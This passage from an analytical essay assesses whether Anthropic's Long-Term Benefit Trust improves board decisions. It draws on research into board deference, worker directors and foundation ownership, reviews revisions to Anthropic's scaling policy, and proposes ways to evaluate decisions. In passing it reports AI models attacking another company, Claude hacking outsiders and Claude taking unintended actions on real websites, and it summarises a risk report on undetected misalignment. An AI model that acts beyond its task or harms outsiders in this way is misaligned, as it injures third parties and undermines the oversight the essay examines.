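The experiments isolate one decision at a time, whereas a real board handles dozens of items with the chief executive in the room. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on complete minutes from 11 Israeli companies, with a year of minutes from each between 2007 and 2009. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and run to 4,758 pages.

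The Israeli government owned nine of the eleven companies outright and about half of the other two. Ministers appointed the directors, who received between $185 and $350 per meeting. Their reappointment did not depend on the company's performance. They resembled a trust's directors in that private investors had not chosen them and could not reward them, but they still had a duty to run the companies as businesses.

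These boards voted against management's view in only 0.9% of cases and partially agreed with it in about another 1.5%. On business issues, the combined figure was 1%. In 99% of decisions, the board considered only one proposal.

The boards also asked for more information or a later update on 8% of the items they discussed, and took the initiative on about 8%, for example by changing the terms of a lease. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

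Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that wanted large cuts to a proposed budget. One told its chief executive to prepare a new budget. The other backed down after its chief executive said that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence in him. The second board's vote appears as agreement in the statistics, although its directors had wanted the cuts.

Another board had to choose between two sets of assumptions for its financial reports, and the choice would dramatically change the reported results. The directors refused to choose and told the parties to agree among themselves. They decided only after several months, when they had no alternative. The delay resembles what Tetlock and Boettger saw in their experiment, though this one concerned accounting.

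Directors also depended on the chief executive for facts. At one company, operating results became so poor that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors eventually made clear they wanted him to leave, and he found another job. The public announcement thanked him for his contribution. Of the four chief executives who left or were leaving during the study, at least two did so under pressure that an outsider could not have seen.

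The minutes leave out conversations between meetings, and one researcher did all the coding. The study also had no comparison group of companies with ordinary shareholders, so we can't tell whether the ministers' appointees were more or less obedient than other directors would have been. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that studies based on interviews, mostly at listed US companies, describe similar deference.

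If Anthropic's board behaves the same way, its votes will provide little evidence about the trust's influence. A board might approve 39 of every 40 proposals because managers had already made them safer, or because directors did not know enough to object. Directors' requests for information and the changes made to proposals would help distinguish between these explanations, but companies rarely publish them.

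### Worker-elected directors in Germany

The best evidence on how whole companies fare comes from Germany, where workers elect some members of many companies' supervisory boards. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and often must approve large investments. Until August 1994, the law required stock corporations, even small ones, to have workers elect at least a third of the supervisory board. A reform then removed this requirement for new stock corporations with 500 or fewer employees but kept it for existing ones.

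*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019; final version 2021) compared companies incorporated shortly before the change with those incorporated shortly after. Two stock corporations set up a few months apart should otherwise be much alike, so lasting differences between the groups probably come from their boards. The main comparison covered a two-year window. Jäger and colleagues also tried windows from six months to five years, and checked that founders had not rushed or delayed incorporation to choose which rules applied.

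The reform did not change the rules for limited liability companies, so an additional test used them to adjust for other differences between older and younger companies. For example, if older stock corporations paid 3% more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies paid 2% more, worker-elected directors would account for only the remaining percentage point.

Worker-elected directors made little or no difference to pay. The estimated wage increases ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the simpler comparisons ruled out an increase above 4%. NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* contrasts this with the effect of union membership in the United States, where researchers typically find that members earn 10% to 20% more than other workers. Workers also did not receive a larger share of the income their companies produced.

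The German companies with worker-elected directors had more capital than those without, and their value added per worker was between 2% and 8% higher. Critics of shared control had predicted that it would discourage investment. They reasoned that once a company has built a factory, workers with board seats could demand more of its earnings, so shareholders who expected this would build a smaller factory or none. Jäger and colleagues found no evidence of higher or lower profits, though they had no data on dividends.

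*Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (NBER, 2020), an earlier version of their paper, reported that companies with worker-elected directors had 40% to 50% more capital in the long run. The later version used a different, smaller sample and focused on wages, so the direction of the effect on investment is more trustworthy than its size.

These findings count against Tirole's warning that shared control makes capital expensive, but only for boards where shareholders keep a majority. On a German board of nine, three worker-elected directors would need two votes from the shareholders' side to pass anything. Anthropic's trust can elect four of seven directors, who could win a vote without persuading anyone else, so investors have more reason to fear them than a one-third minority.

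Older research hints that workers on boards have more effect when they have more power. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Svejnar of the coal, iron and steel industries, where a 1951 law gave workers half the board seats at larger companies. Svejnar found that wages rose by about 6% compared with other industries. He compared whole industries, which could have diverged for other reasons, so his study is much weaker evidence than the comparison around 1994.

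Work on other countries has mostly confirmed that the usual forms of worker representation change little. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, studied national reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s and found no effects on countries' economic results or on the quality of relations between workers and employers. A 2021 summary of the same project, under the same title on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also draws on a natural experiment in Finland and concludes that the effects on workers and companies are either zero or small and positive.

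One explanation from Jäger, Noy and Schoefer is that the laws give workers little authority. Another is that workers in these countries already have informal influence, so a board seat adds little. They also suggest that unions and collective bargaining may affect what board seats can achieve. The first explanation reconciles the German results with the Swedish survey. Worker-appointed directors may want different things from other directors but lack the votes to get them, so wages stay the same. German supervisory boards usually decide unanimously, so any influence worker-elected directors have must come mainly from persuasion before the vote.

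The trust's directors were in a similar position to worker representatives on German boards while they were a minority. If the German pattern holds, they would have changed few outcomes by voting, and the fourth seat matters a great deal. But a board seat's effect on wages is a poor guide to its effect on safety. German unions already bargain over pay outside the boardroom, whereas nobody bargains with an AI company on behalf of the public, so the trust's seats could add more than the German workers' seats do.

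### Foundation-owned companies

Unlike German workers, a foundation that controls a company has a majority of the votes. Denmark has many such companies, including Novo Nordisk, and the economist Steen Thomsen has led much of the research on them.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies listed in Copenhagen. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the others, including in risk-adjusted returns to shareholders. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark changed their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

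These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a company needs profit-seeking owners to be well run. But they do not show that foundation ownership helps a company last, because founders choose which companies to leave to foundations. Suppose that companies with cautious founders have a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, whoever owns them, and that other companies have a 20% chance. If only cautious founders set up foundations, and a quarter of the remaining companies also had cautious founders, 60% of the foundation-owned companies would survive but only 30% of the others, even though ownership had no effect.

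Timing can also skew comparisons between foundation-owned companies and others, because founders usually hand over businesses that have already succeeded, and companies that fail early never get a foundation owner. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but they can't easily measure how cautious a founder was. No reform has ever used a cutoff date to decide which companies have foundation owners, as the German reform did for worker-elected directors.

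Even if foundation ownership does help companies survive, that would not show that a trust protects the public, since the Danish foundations depend on their companies' profits. A tobacco company could borrow little, keep its managers and last for a century while harming its customers.

A foundation can also wait out a decade of poor results if its company owes little. Waiting would be harder at a company with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's.

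### Faster decisions and larger mistakes

The Israeli boards met about 14 times a year on average. A monthly meeting is often sufficient for approving a budget or a lease. But in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were attacking another company, and a board that met monthly could easily have learned of the attack only after it was over. An AI company's directors therefore have to decide in advance what managers may do without asking them, and none of these studies examined how well boards do that.

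Most of the German companies had fewer than 500 employees. A board that set wages badly could correct them the following year, but some mistakes with AI might be impossible to correct. Very high stakes could make directors study a decision more closely than they would a pay rise, but could also make them more tempted to delay or let somebody else decide.

Rare disasters are difficult to study statistically. Every company pays wages, so a modest sample can reveal a difference of a few percent in pay. But an AI company would need about 300 model releases without a catastrophe before anybody could say, with 95% confidence, that its risk per release was below 1%. The studies of individual directors are therefore more useful for judging a trust than the studies of company results. An AI company's directors, like other directors, are likely to bring their values with them, defend their past decisions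 and rely on the chief executive for facts.

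## What is known of Anthropic's decisions under the trust

Anthropic, like most companies, does not publish its board's minutes, so outsiders must infer the trust's influence from policies, filings and public statements. The trust also had too few directors to win a vote on their own, except for a few weeks in spring 2026 between Vas Narasimhan's arrival and Jay Kreps's departure.

The table lists four decisions in which the board must have taken part, because Delaware law or Anthropic's own policy required it.

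| Decision | Shareholders' short-term interest | Known part of the board or trust | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do (February 2026) | In favor, because the promise could have forced a delay | The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust | What the trustees advised and how directors voted |
| Giving the trust powers over outside reviews of risk (April 2026) | Mildly against, because a critical review could hurt sales | The board approved it while the trust's directors were in the majority | Whether the trustees asked for these powers |
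| Putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund (announced October 2026) | Against, because shareholders give up part of the company | The board must authorize new shares, and stockholders also had to approve | Whether the trust supported it |
| Creating the founders' Class F share (November 2026) | Against, for outside investors who lost influence | The board had to approve it, almost certainly with a trust-elected director in favor | Whether the trust got anything in return |

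Three well-known decisions are missing from the table. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It also clashed with the US Defense Department that year over permitted uses of Claude. In October, it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic presented all three as company decisions, and it is unclear whether the board or the trust had a part in them.

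### The trust's part in the Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust's clearest formal role in safety decisions comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest that Anthropic listed on December 2. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Under this version:

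- The company must regularly brief the trust on matters related to Risk Reports, such as training, tests and safeguards.
- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and then promptly send it to the board and the trust.
- The board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway.
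- The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.
- The board must consult the trust before it changes the policy.

The approval rule gives the trustees a veto, but whether it applies depends on the reasons managers give. Suppose a new model carried a 1% risk of catastrophe. If Dario Amodei argued that the model's benefits justified the risk, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the report themselves, and the trustees would receive a copy. If he argued that rivals were about to create nearly the same risk, so that Anthropic would add only 0.1%, the report would need the trustees' agreement. A chief executive who expected them to refuse would have a reason to justify the model by its benefits and not mention rivals.

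GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says the trust must approve any decision that rests even partly on such a comparison. Version 3.4 of the policy requires approval only if the comparison plays "a major role", and it does not specify who decides what counts as major.

The trustees approve Risk Reports but not model releases, and Anthropic does not write a full Risk Report for every model. When it releases a much more capable model, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks. When it uses such a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The policy does not give the trustees a vote on these analyses.

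The board could remove the veto altogether, since it must consult the trust about changes but doesn't need its consent. The trustees would have to rely on their directors to vote the change down. The trustees also get less information than the board about breaches of the policy. The company must update the board every quarter on employees' confidential reports of possible breaches, but it has no such duty to the trust.

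Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) suggests that the veto may seldom apply. Its chapter on misaligned AI argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. These claims concern Anthropic's own models, so they probably did not trigger the rule about comparisons with other developers.

According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluation group METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. If Anthropic arranged this as an external review under its policy, the trustees must have approved METR as the reviewer. They might also have requested the review, which would be a real use of their power that outsiders cannot see.

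### How the policy changed as the trust gained directors

Anthropic adopted the first version of the policy in September 2023, before the trust had elected any directors to the board. The company keeps a log of later changes, so readers can see whether each revision tightened or loosened the policy and compare that with the number of trust-elected directors at the time.

| Version | Trust-elected directors | What became looser | What became stricter |
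|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | 1 | Full assessments every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing methods | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal and outside criticism |
| 2.1, March 2025 | 1 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for weapons capabilities |
| 2.2, May 2025 | 1 or 2 | A security standard covered fewer kinds of insider | Nothing listed |
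| 3.0, February 2026 | 2 or 3 | No promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of rivals | Regular Risk Reports and a public safety roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | 3 | Little change | A statement that Anthropic might pause in more situations |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | 4 | Nothing listed | The trust's powers over outside review; regular briefings for the trust |
| 3.3, May 2026 | 3 or 4 | Unclear: the threshold for novel weapons changed | Unclear |
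| 3.4, July 2026 | 3 | Fewer employees see unredacted reports; a narrower threshold for automated research | A duty to disclose redactions |

Over these revisions, Anthropic mostly loosened its promises about how safe a model must be, and mostly added duties to report and accept review. This partly supports the accusation of drift that the Center for AI Safety made in November 2026. A company under commercial pressure would welcome this trade, because a report usually costs much less than a delay. Anthropic says it made the changes because its early rules were too rigid and testing methods went out of date quickly. That is plausible for a policy first written in 2023, but it explains the changes to testing methods better than the change in February 2026.

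Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of the policy in its announcement as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The main reason the policy gives for dropping the old promise is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

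Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has a clear lead over everybody else. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic does not yet match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

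The trust's directors held at most three of the six occupied seats in February. They could have stopped the change only if they all opposed it, and perhaps not even then if the chief executive already had a deciding vote. The new version did require the trust's approval for reports that rely on comparisons with rivals. The trustees may have insisted on this in return for the loosening, or managers may have offered it.

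Version 3.2 is the best evidence that the trust's directors changed something. It took effect 15 days after Narasimhan's arrival gave them a majority, and it gave the trustees new powers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose all changes to the policy, so Amodei must have supported this one. Two weeks is also a short time to propose, draft and approve new rules, so the work may have begun before the trust's directors had a majority. Anthropic filed confidential papers for its public offering in June, and it could have strengthened outside review as part of preparing for the attention that followed.

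### The founders' share and the Public Benefit Fund

Delaware law requires a board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. When Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve Class F in September, the trust had elected three of the board's six members. If all three had opposed Class F, the vote would have tied. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie only if he had no conflict of interest, and he had one because he would help direct the new share. If he and Daniela Amodei had both stepped aside, four directors would have remained, three of them elected by the trust.

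Unless a director missed the meeting, at least one trust-elected director must have voted for Class F. The trustees probably knew about it beforehand, since Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the trust must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

The trust's directors may have had good reason to agree, since public investors might care less about safety than the founders, whom Anthropic's filing, as reported by KSL, describes as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But Class F also gives the people who run the company, together with their co-founders, lasting control of three board seats. The trust's directors were in a strong position to ask for something in exchange, such as a fixed expiry date for Class F, which it still lacks.

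The Public Benefit Fund was more clearly expensive for shareholders. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) valued 5% of the company at $48.25 billion, based on its last private funding round. At the offering price of $83 a share, the same stake would be worth about $70 billion. Anthropic announced the fund on October 18 without explaining who would govern it.

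Even so, the fund is weak evidence that the trust works. It could be created only if stockholders approved, so the directors were not defying them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the fund is separate from the trust and will give money to charities and possibly to people AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs. Shareholders can make donations like these themselves.

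### Whom the trust has chosen, and how long it took

The trust's appointments of directors are the decisions that outsiders can most confidently attribute to it. It has chosen executives, none known mainly for work on AI risk, and they hold important positions on the board. Two of them made up the safety and risk committee in October 2026, and another, Reed Hastings, was the lead independent director.

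The trustees have chosen fellow trustees for broader reasons. Anthropic highlighted Ben Bernanke's leadership of the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence even when it contradicted "the prevailing wisdom of the field". That habit is useful for someone who must read Risk Reports, although Stubbs's main expertise is astrophysics.

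Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, seven months after joining, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His departure raises a more serious question about independence. Trustees receive pay only for their time (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*), but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with them, and Anthropic may have wanted him for his experience of law and foreign policy. A rule against hiring trustees for a year or two after they leave would remove this incentive.

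The trust has also had vacancies for long periods. From April 2024 to June 2025, only three of the five trustee positions were filled. Three trustees can still vote, but they have less time and expertise than five would to study a technical report or search for directors. Morley and colleagues add that the trustees must consult the company on certain key matters, which could slow them further.

Director seats have stayed empty too. An early version of the trust was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Kreps did not join until May 2024. After he left two years later, his seat stayed vacant for more than four months, while Anthropic prepared its offering and asked shareholders to approve Class F. With a fourth director, the trust's directors could have defeated that change by voting together, without relying on Amodei's conflict of interest to stop him from breaking a tie. The trustees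 might have had trouble finding a suitable person without conflicts of interest, but the vacancy left them without a majority while the company was rewriting the rules about who controls it.

### Three explanations for Anthropic's caution

The release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to credit the trust with a cautious decision. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organizations and to defensive cybersecurity work. Selling it widely would probably have earned more money immediately.

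The founders' own views could explain this even if the trust had no influence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Amodei was working at OpenAI in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to generate convincing fake text.

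Anthropic could also have made the decision for commercial and legal reasons. It was approaching a public offering, and it would have faced lawsuits and angry customers if criminals had used its model to break into important systems. The restricted release let Anthropic show the model's abilities to companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco while protecting itself from blame.

Amodei counts the delay among several decisions that helped safety at a high commercial cost. The others include using strict filters against biological weapons, supporting the California AI safety law SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledges that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, compelled it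 to act as it did.

The trust could have affected the Mythos release only if managers wanted a wider release or expected trouble from the trust if they tried one. Amodei's pride in the delay suggests that directors did not have to outvote him. The trust also had only three directors in early April, a week before Narasimhan joined. Managers could still have restricted the release partly because they expected difficult questions from the trustees. This is hard to rule out, but evidence for it is also hard to find.

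The trust's influence is especially hard to separate from the founders' because the founders created the trust. Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" with the power to elect directors. People who worry about AI risk are more likely both to set up such a body and to restrict a dangerous model, so Anthropic would probably be cautious even if the trust had no effect.

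The three explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. Prudence should produce less caution once caution no longer benefits the company, and the founders' influence should fade as they leave. Only the trust has a formal power meant to survive both changes, and Anthropic has not yet been through either.

### Decisions that critics hold against Anthropic

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, compiled a list of nine decisions and statements that he thought cast doubt on Anthropic's commitment to safety. Besides version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, it included

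- $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research,
- a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules about models that Anthropic uses internally,
- a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back, and
- a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

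Amodei replied in October 2026 that the spending was ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility that its revised policies allowed. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He also argued that the company has to stay at the frontier to raise standards across the industry, an argument that could justify nearly any spending on better models.

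Calvin was criticizing the company rather than its trustees, and some of his complaints have little to do with the trustees. Contracts for computing power are ordinary commercial strategy, which trustees could reasonably leave to managers, and letters to Congress seldom need a board's approval. But automating AI research is the sort of long-range risk for which Anthropic created the trust. The trustees have not publicly objected to the pace of this work, though they may have done so privately.

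Some of Anthropic's former allies have criticized it publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September over safety concerns and joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of making companies compete on safety.

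Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before the offering. If that part concerns automated AI research, the trustees may soon have more to do, because their powers over outside review become much more important. Anthropic would reach the policy's threshold for automated research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation helped to double the pace of AI progress. It would then have to obtain an outside review of any Risk Report on those models whose public version leaves out important information. The trustees can decide on their own that a public version does so.

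## What evidence would show better decisions

Decision quality means how good a board's decision was given what the directors knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they made it. The outcome alone can mislead, because an approved model may cause an accident or do no harm whether the board was careful or careless.

### Why results mislead

People find it hard to ignore results when they judge a decision, even when they try. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect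 and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and the instructions reminded them to judge the thinking behind it.

The physician's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were the same. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many repeated the answers they remembered giving. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that results affected the ratings.

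Baron and Hershey told participants the odds to rule out a separate error called hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Nobody states the odds of an AI accident so clearly, so people judging a board after one could both think the danger had been obvious and blame the directors for bad luck.

Results are still useful in two ways. If outsiders don't know what a board knew, a disaster gives them reason to suspect that the board ignored a warning. A series of results also helps people estimate future risks, although catastrophes are too rare to provide one. For example, if 5 of a company's first 20 releases led to incidents that nobody had predicted, its directors should expect more trouble from the next release.

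Good results can also follow a decision that the board barely examined. Anthropic reported in 2026 that security teams had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office could now write its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. These benefits don't show how well Anthropic's directors weighed the risks of releasing the models. The five "pillars" of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* are even less closely tied to the board's decisions. One is that AI safety becomes a universal practice "backstopped by law", which depends mostly on governments and other companies.

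### Needless delay is also a mistake

A board that delays more releases is more cautious but may not be deciding better. Suppose a company considers 100 releases with the same stakes as in the earlier example, where each release earns $2 billion and an accident would do $400 billion of harm. Twenty of the releases carry a 1% risk and the other 80 carry a 0.25% risk. If everyone's money counts equally, delaying a riskier release gains $2 billion on average, and delaying a safer one loses $1 billion.

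| Board | Riskier releases delayed | Safer releases delayed | Expected net gain from the delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board | 8 | 2 | $14 billion |
| Trust board with good judgment | 18 | 12 | $24 billion |
| Trust board with poor judgment | 8 | 22 | −$6 billion |

Both trust boards delay 30% of releases, so a study that only counted delays would find no difference between them. Delay can also do more than financial harm. People who run flawed software, for example, get no help from a model that finds security flaws until it is released. A trust's directors might even improve a decision by persuading colleagues not to postpone a release merely because they fear blame.

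### Criteria to settle in advance

Critics and supporters of a trust disagree about how much a board should sacrifice for outsiders. They could still agree, before anyone knows the results, to ask the same questions about every important decision:

- Did the board compare real alternatives, such as a full release, a restricted release and a month's delay?
- Did directors ask for information that could have changed their minds, and did they receive it?
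- Did they record forecasts that somebody could later score?
- Did anyone argue against the proposal, and did the others answer the argument?
- Did the board estimate how likely the decision was to harm outsiders, and how badly?

Ordinary workplaces already review decisions in a similar way. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), citing Baron and Hershey, advises people who review cases to consider what was known at the time and to ask how colleagues reached their decisions.

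Directors will probably find the question about harm to outsiders the hardest to answer well. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about public benefit or understand how to measure it. A second estimate of the harm from someone outside the industry would help.

A board could do everything on this list and still choose badly, so reviewers should also check whether the decision follows from the board's own numbers. Suppose directors record a 1% risk and say they give outsiders half the weight of shareholders. With the stakes in the earlier example, delay is the better choice at any weight above about 44%, so the board should delay. If it releases the model anyway, the directors should explain which number they no longer accept.

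This check partly answers Michael Jensen's objection that a manager with several goals can excuse anything. Critics might still think the board gives outsiders too much weight, but they could see that weight and argue about it. Directors would also find it harder to change the weight to suit themselves in each decision.

### Statements, votes and resignations

Public statements are weak evidence because a company will usually praise its own arrangements whether or not they work. Anthropic's *Hard questions*, for example, describes the trust as having provided "impartial oversight". It would mean more if the trustees used their commentary in the annual report to criticize a specific decision and Anthropic then changed it, though trustees could fake independence by criticizing something minor. If the trustees praised the company's safety work while knowing about a serious problem that later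 came to light, that would count against them.

Votes and resignations are better evidence, because a director who opposes colleagues or gives up a seat loses something by it. But they mainly show that people disagreed, and the dissenter may have been wrong. Suppose a trust-elected director resigned because the board had ignored a failed safety test. The trust would deserve some credit for choosing a director who cared about the test, but the trustees' next step would matter more. The trust would have improved the decision if they appointed someone who got the company to repeat the test, but it would have failed if they left the seat empty or chose someone more compliant. Managers can hide such conflicts by withdrawing a proposal before the vote or waiting for a difficult director's term to end.

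### Minutes and recorded forecasts

Board minutes can show influence that doesn't appear in votes. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, and Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired many of them. If Anthropic published similar records of its board meetings, readers could see whether trust-elected directors asked for tests, whether managers changed their plans as a result, and whether those changes made sense given what the board knew. Minutes showing that these directors approved everything without asking a question would be evidence against the trust.

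Directors who expect their minutes to be published may move their real discussions to the telephone. Readers could partly detect this by comparing the minutes with the papers the board received. If a 200-page report on a model's dangers got two lines in the minutes, the board either hardly discussed it or discussed it elsewhere.

Forecasts are harder to reinterpret afterward. Before each major decision, directors could privately write down the chance that, for example, outside researchers will get past a model's safeguards within 30 days of its release. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A director who said 80% would score 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not, while a director who always said 50% would score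 0.25.

The trust would have evidence in its favor if the board's forecasts became more accurate after trust-elected directors joined, or if those directors forecast more accurately than their colleagues on the same questions. Evidence against the trust would include its directors repeatedly predicting serious incidents that didn't happen, or forecasting no better than a guess based on how often such events had happened before. Scoring a single forecast of a catastrophe would reveal little, but scoring dozens of forecasts about smaller incidents could show whether a director judges risk reliably.

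Some forecasts cannot be scored. If directors put the chance of an incident after release at 5% and then cancel the release, nobody finds out whether they were right. They should therefore also forecast events whose outcomes will be known whether or not the model is released, such as whether a rival will release a comparable model within three months.

Directors could get good scores by choosing easy questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 20 events that almost never happen will probably get a near-perfect score without any insight. To prevent this, someone other than the directors should write the questions, and outside forecasters should answer them too.

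### The same cases for every director

Researchers could test directly whether a trust chooses different kinds of directors than shareholders do by giving all the directors the same written cases, as Adams and colleagues did in Sweden. One case might describe the release in the earlier example. Each director would see it at several levels of risk, mixed in with ordinary questions about pay and acquisitions.

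In that example, a director who counts outsiders in full should switch from release to delay at a risk of about 0.5%, while one who cares only about shareholders should switch at about 5%. If trust-elected directors switched at 1% and shareholder-elected directors at 4%, the trust would have chosen people who give outsiders more weight. If both groups switched at the same point, the trust's choice of directors would have made no difference, at least on this question. If trust-elected directors wanted to delay even at a risk of 0.1%, they would be too cautious.

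Anthropic's board is too small for this test. In mid-November 2026, according to Ortutay, the trust had elected three directors and other shareholders had elected three. Suppose all three trust-elected directors chose delay and the other three chose release. Even if who elected the directors had no effect on their choices, a three-to-three split would fall exactly along these lines, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time.

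Researchers could add directors from public benefit corporations that have no trust but give directors the same duty to balance interests. Ortutay mentions Warby Parker (glasses), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software). These companies are much smaller than Anthropic and do different work, but the comparison would help separate the effect of being chosen by a trust from the effect of the legal duty.

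Directors who guessed the purpose of the study might give answers that made them look good. Changing only the level of risk between versions of a case would make this harder, because directors would have to judge which level called for delay. Promising anonymity would also help, but researchers could keep that promise only by combining answers from many companies, because people could guess who had said what on a board of seven.

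### Reviewers who do not know how it ended

Outside reviewers could grade real decisions without learning the results. The company would compile a file for each decision containing the papers the directors received, the options they discussed, their forecasts and their reasons. An editor would remove the outcome, the company's name and any mention of who had elected the directors. At least two reviewers would grade each file independently, using criteria that critics and supporters had already accepted.

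The files should cover both delays and releases that went ahead, because a board's worst mistake may be failing to discuss a danger. Higher grades at companies with trusts would count in the trusts' favor, especially if both releases and delays were graded higher. If reviewers saw no difference, or found most of the extra delays needless, that would count against the trusts.

Managers who expected a review could write flattering papers or leave out an embarrassing warning. Baron and Hershey point out that judging by results makes more sense when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. Reviewers should therefore grade each file first, then learn the outcome and look for missing information. They could lower a grade if someone had hidden a warning, but not just because the decision turned out badly.

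Hiding the company's identity would also be difficult. Anyone who follows AI would recognize Claude Mythos Preview from a file about a model restricted to about 40 organizations. Researchers could ask reviewers to guess the company after grading, then check whether those who guessed correctly graded differently.

### When seats change hands

Blind reviews could show that Anthropic decides well, but not that its trust is the reason, because careful founders might decide equally well without one. Researchers could learn more about the cause by comparing decisions before and after the trust gains or loses a director. If proposals reached the board better tested after a gain and less well tested after a loss, the trust would probably deserve some of the credit. If nothing changed, either the seat did not matter or managers had already adapted to the trust.

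Managers can distort this comparison by making a decision early, before a new director arrives. A vacancy caused by a director's illness is better evidence than one caused by a quarrel, because a quarrel may be a sign of other changes at the company. Researchers would also need to know when a change happened, and public announcements can lag. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023) notes that companies may in limited circumstances delay announcing a new officer.

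Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That change may be years away, but it would be the most informative one. If decisions stayed careful afterward, the trust would be a likely reason, though new laws or experienced staff could also explain it. If decisions got worse, the trust would have failed at much of its purpose, which is to preserve the mission without the founders.

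### How many decisions a study would need

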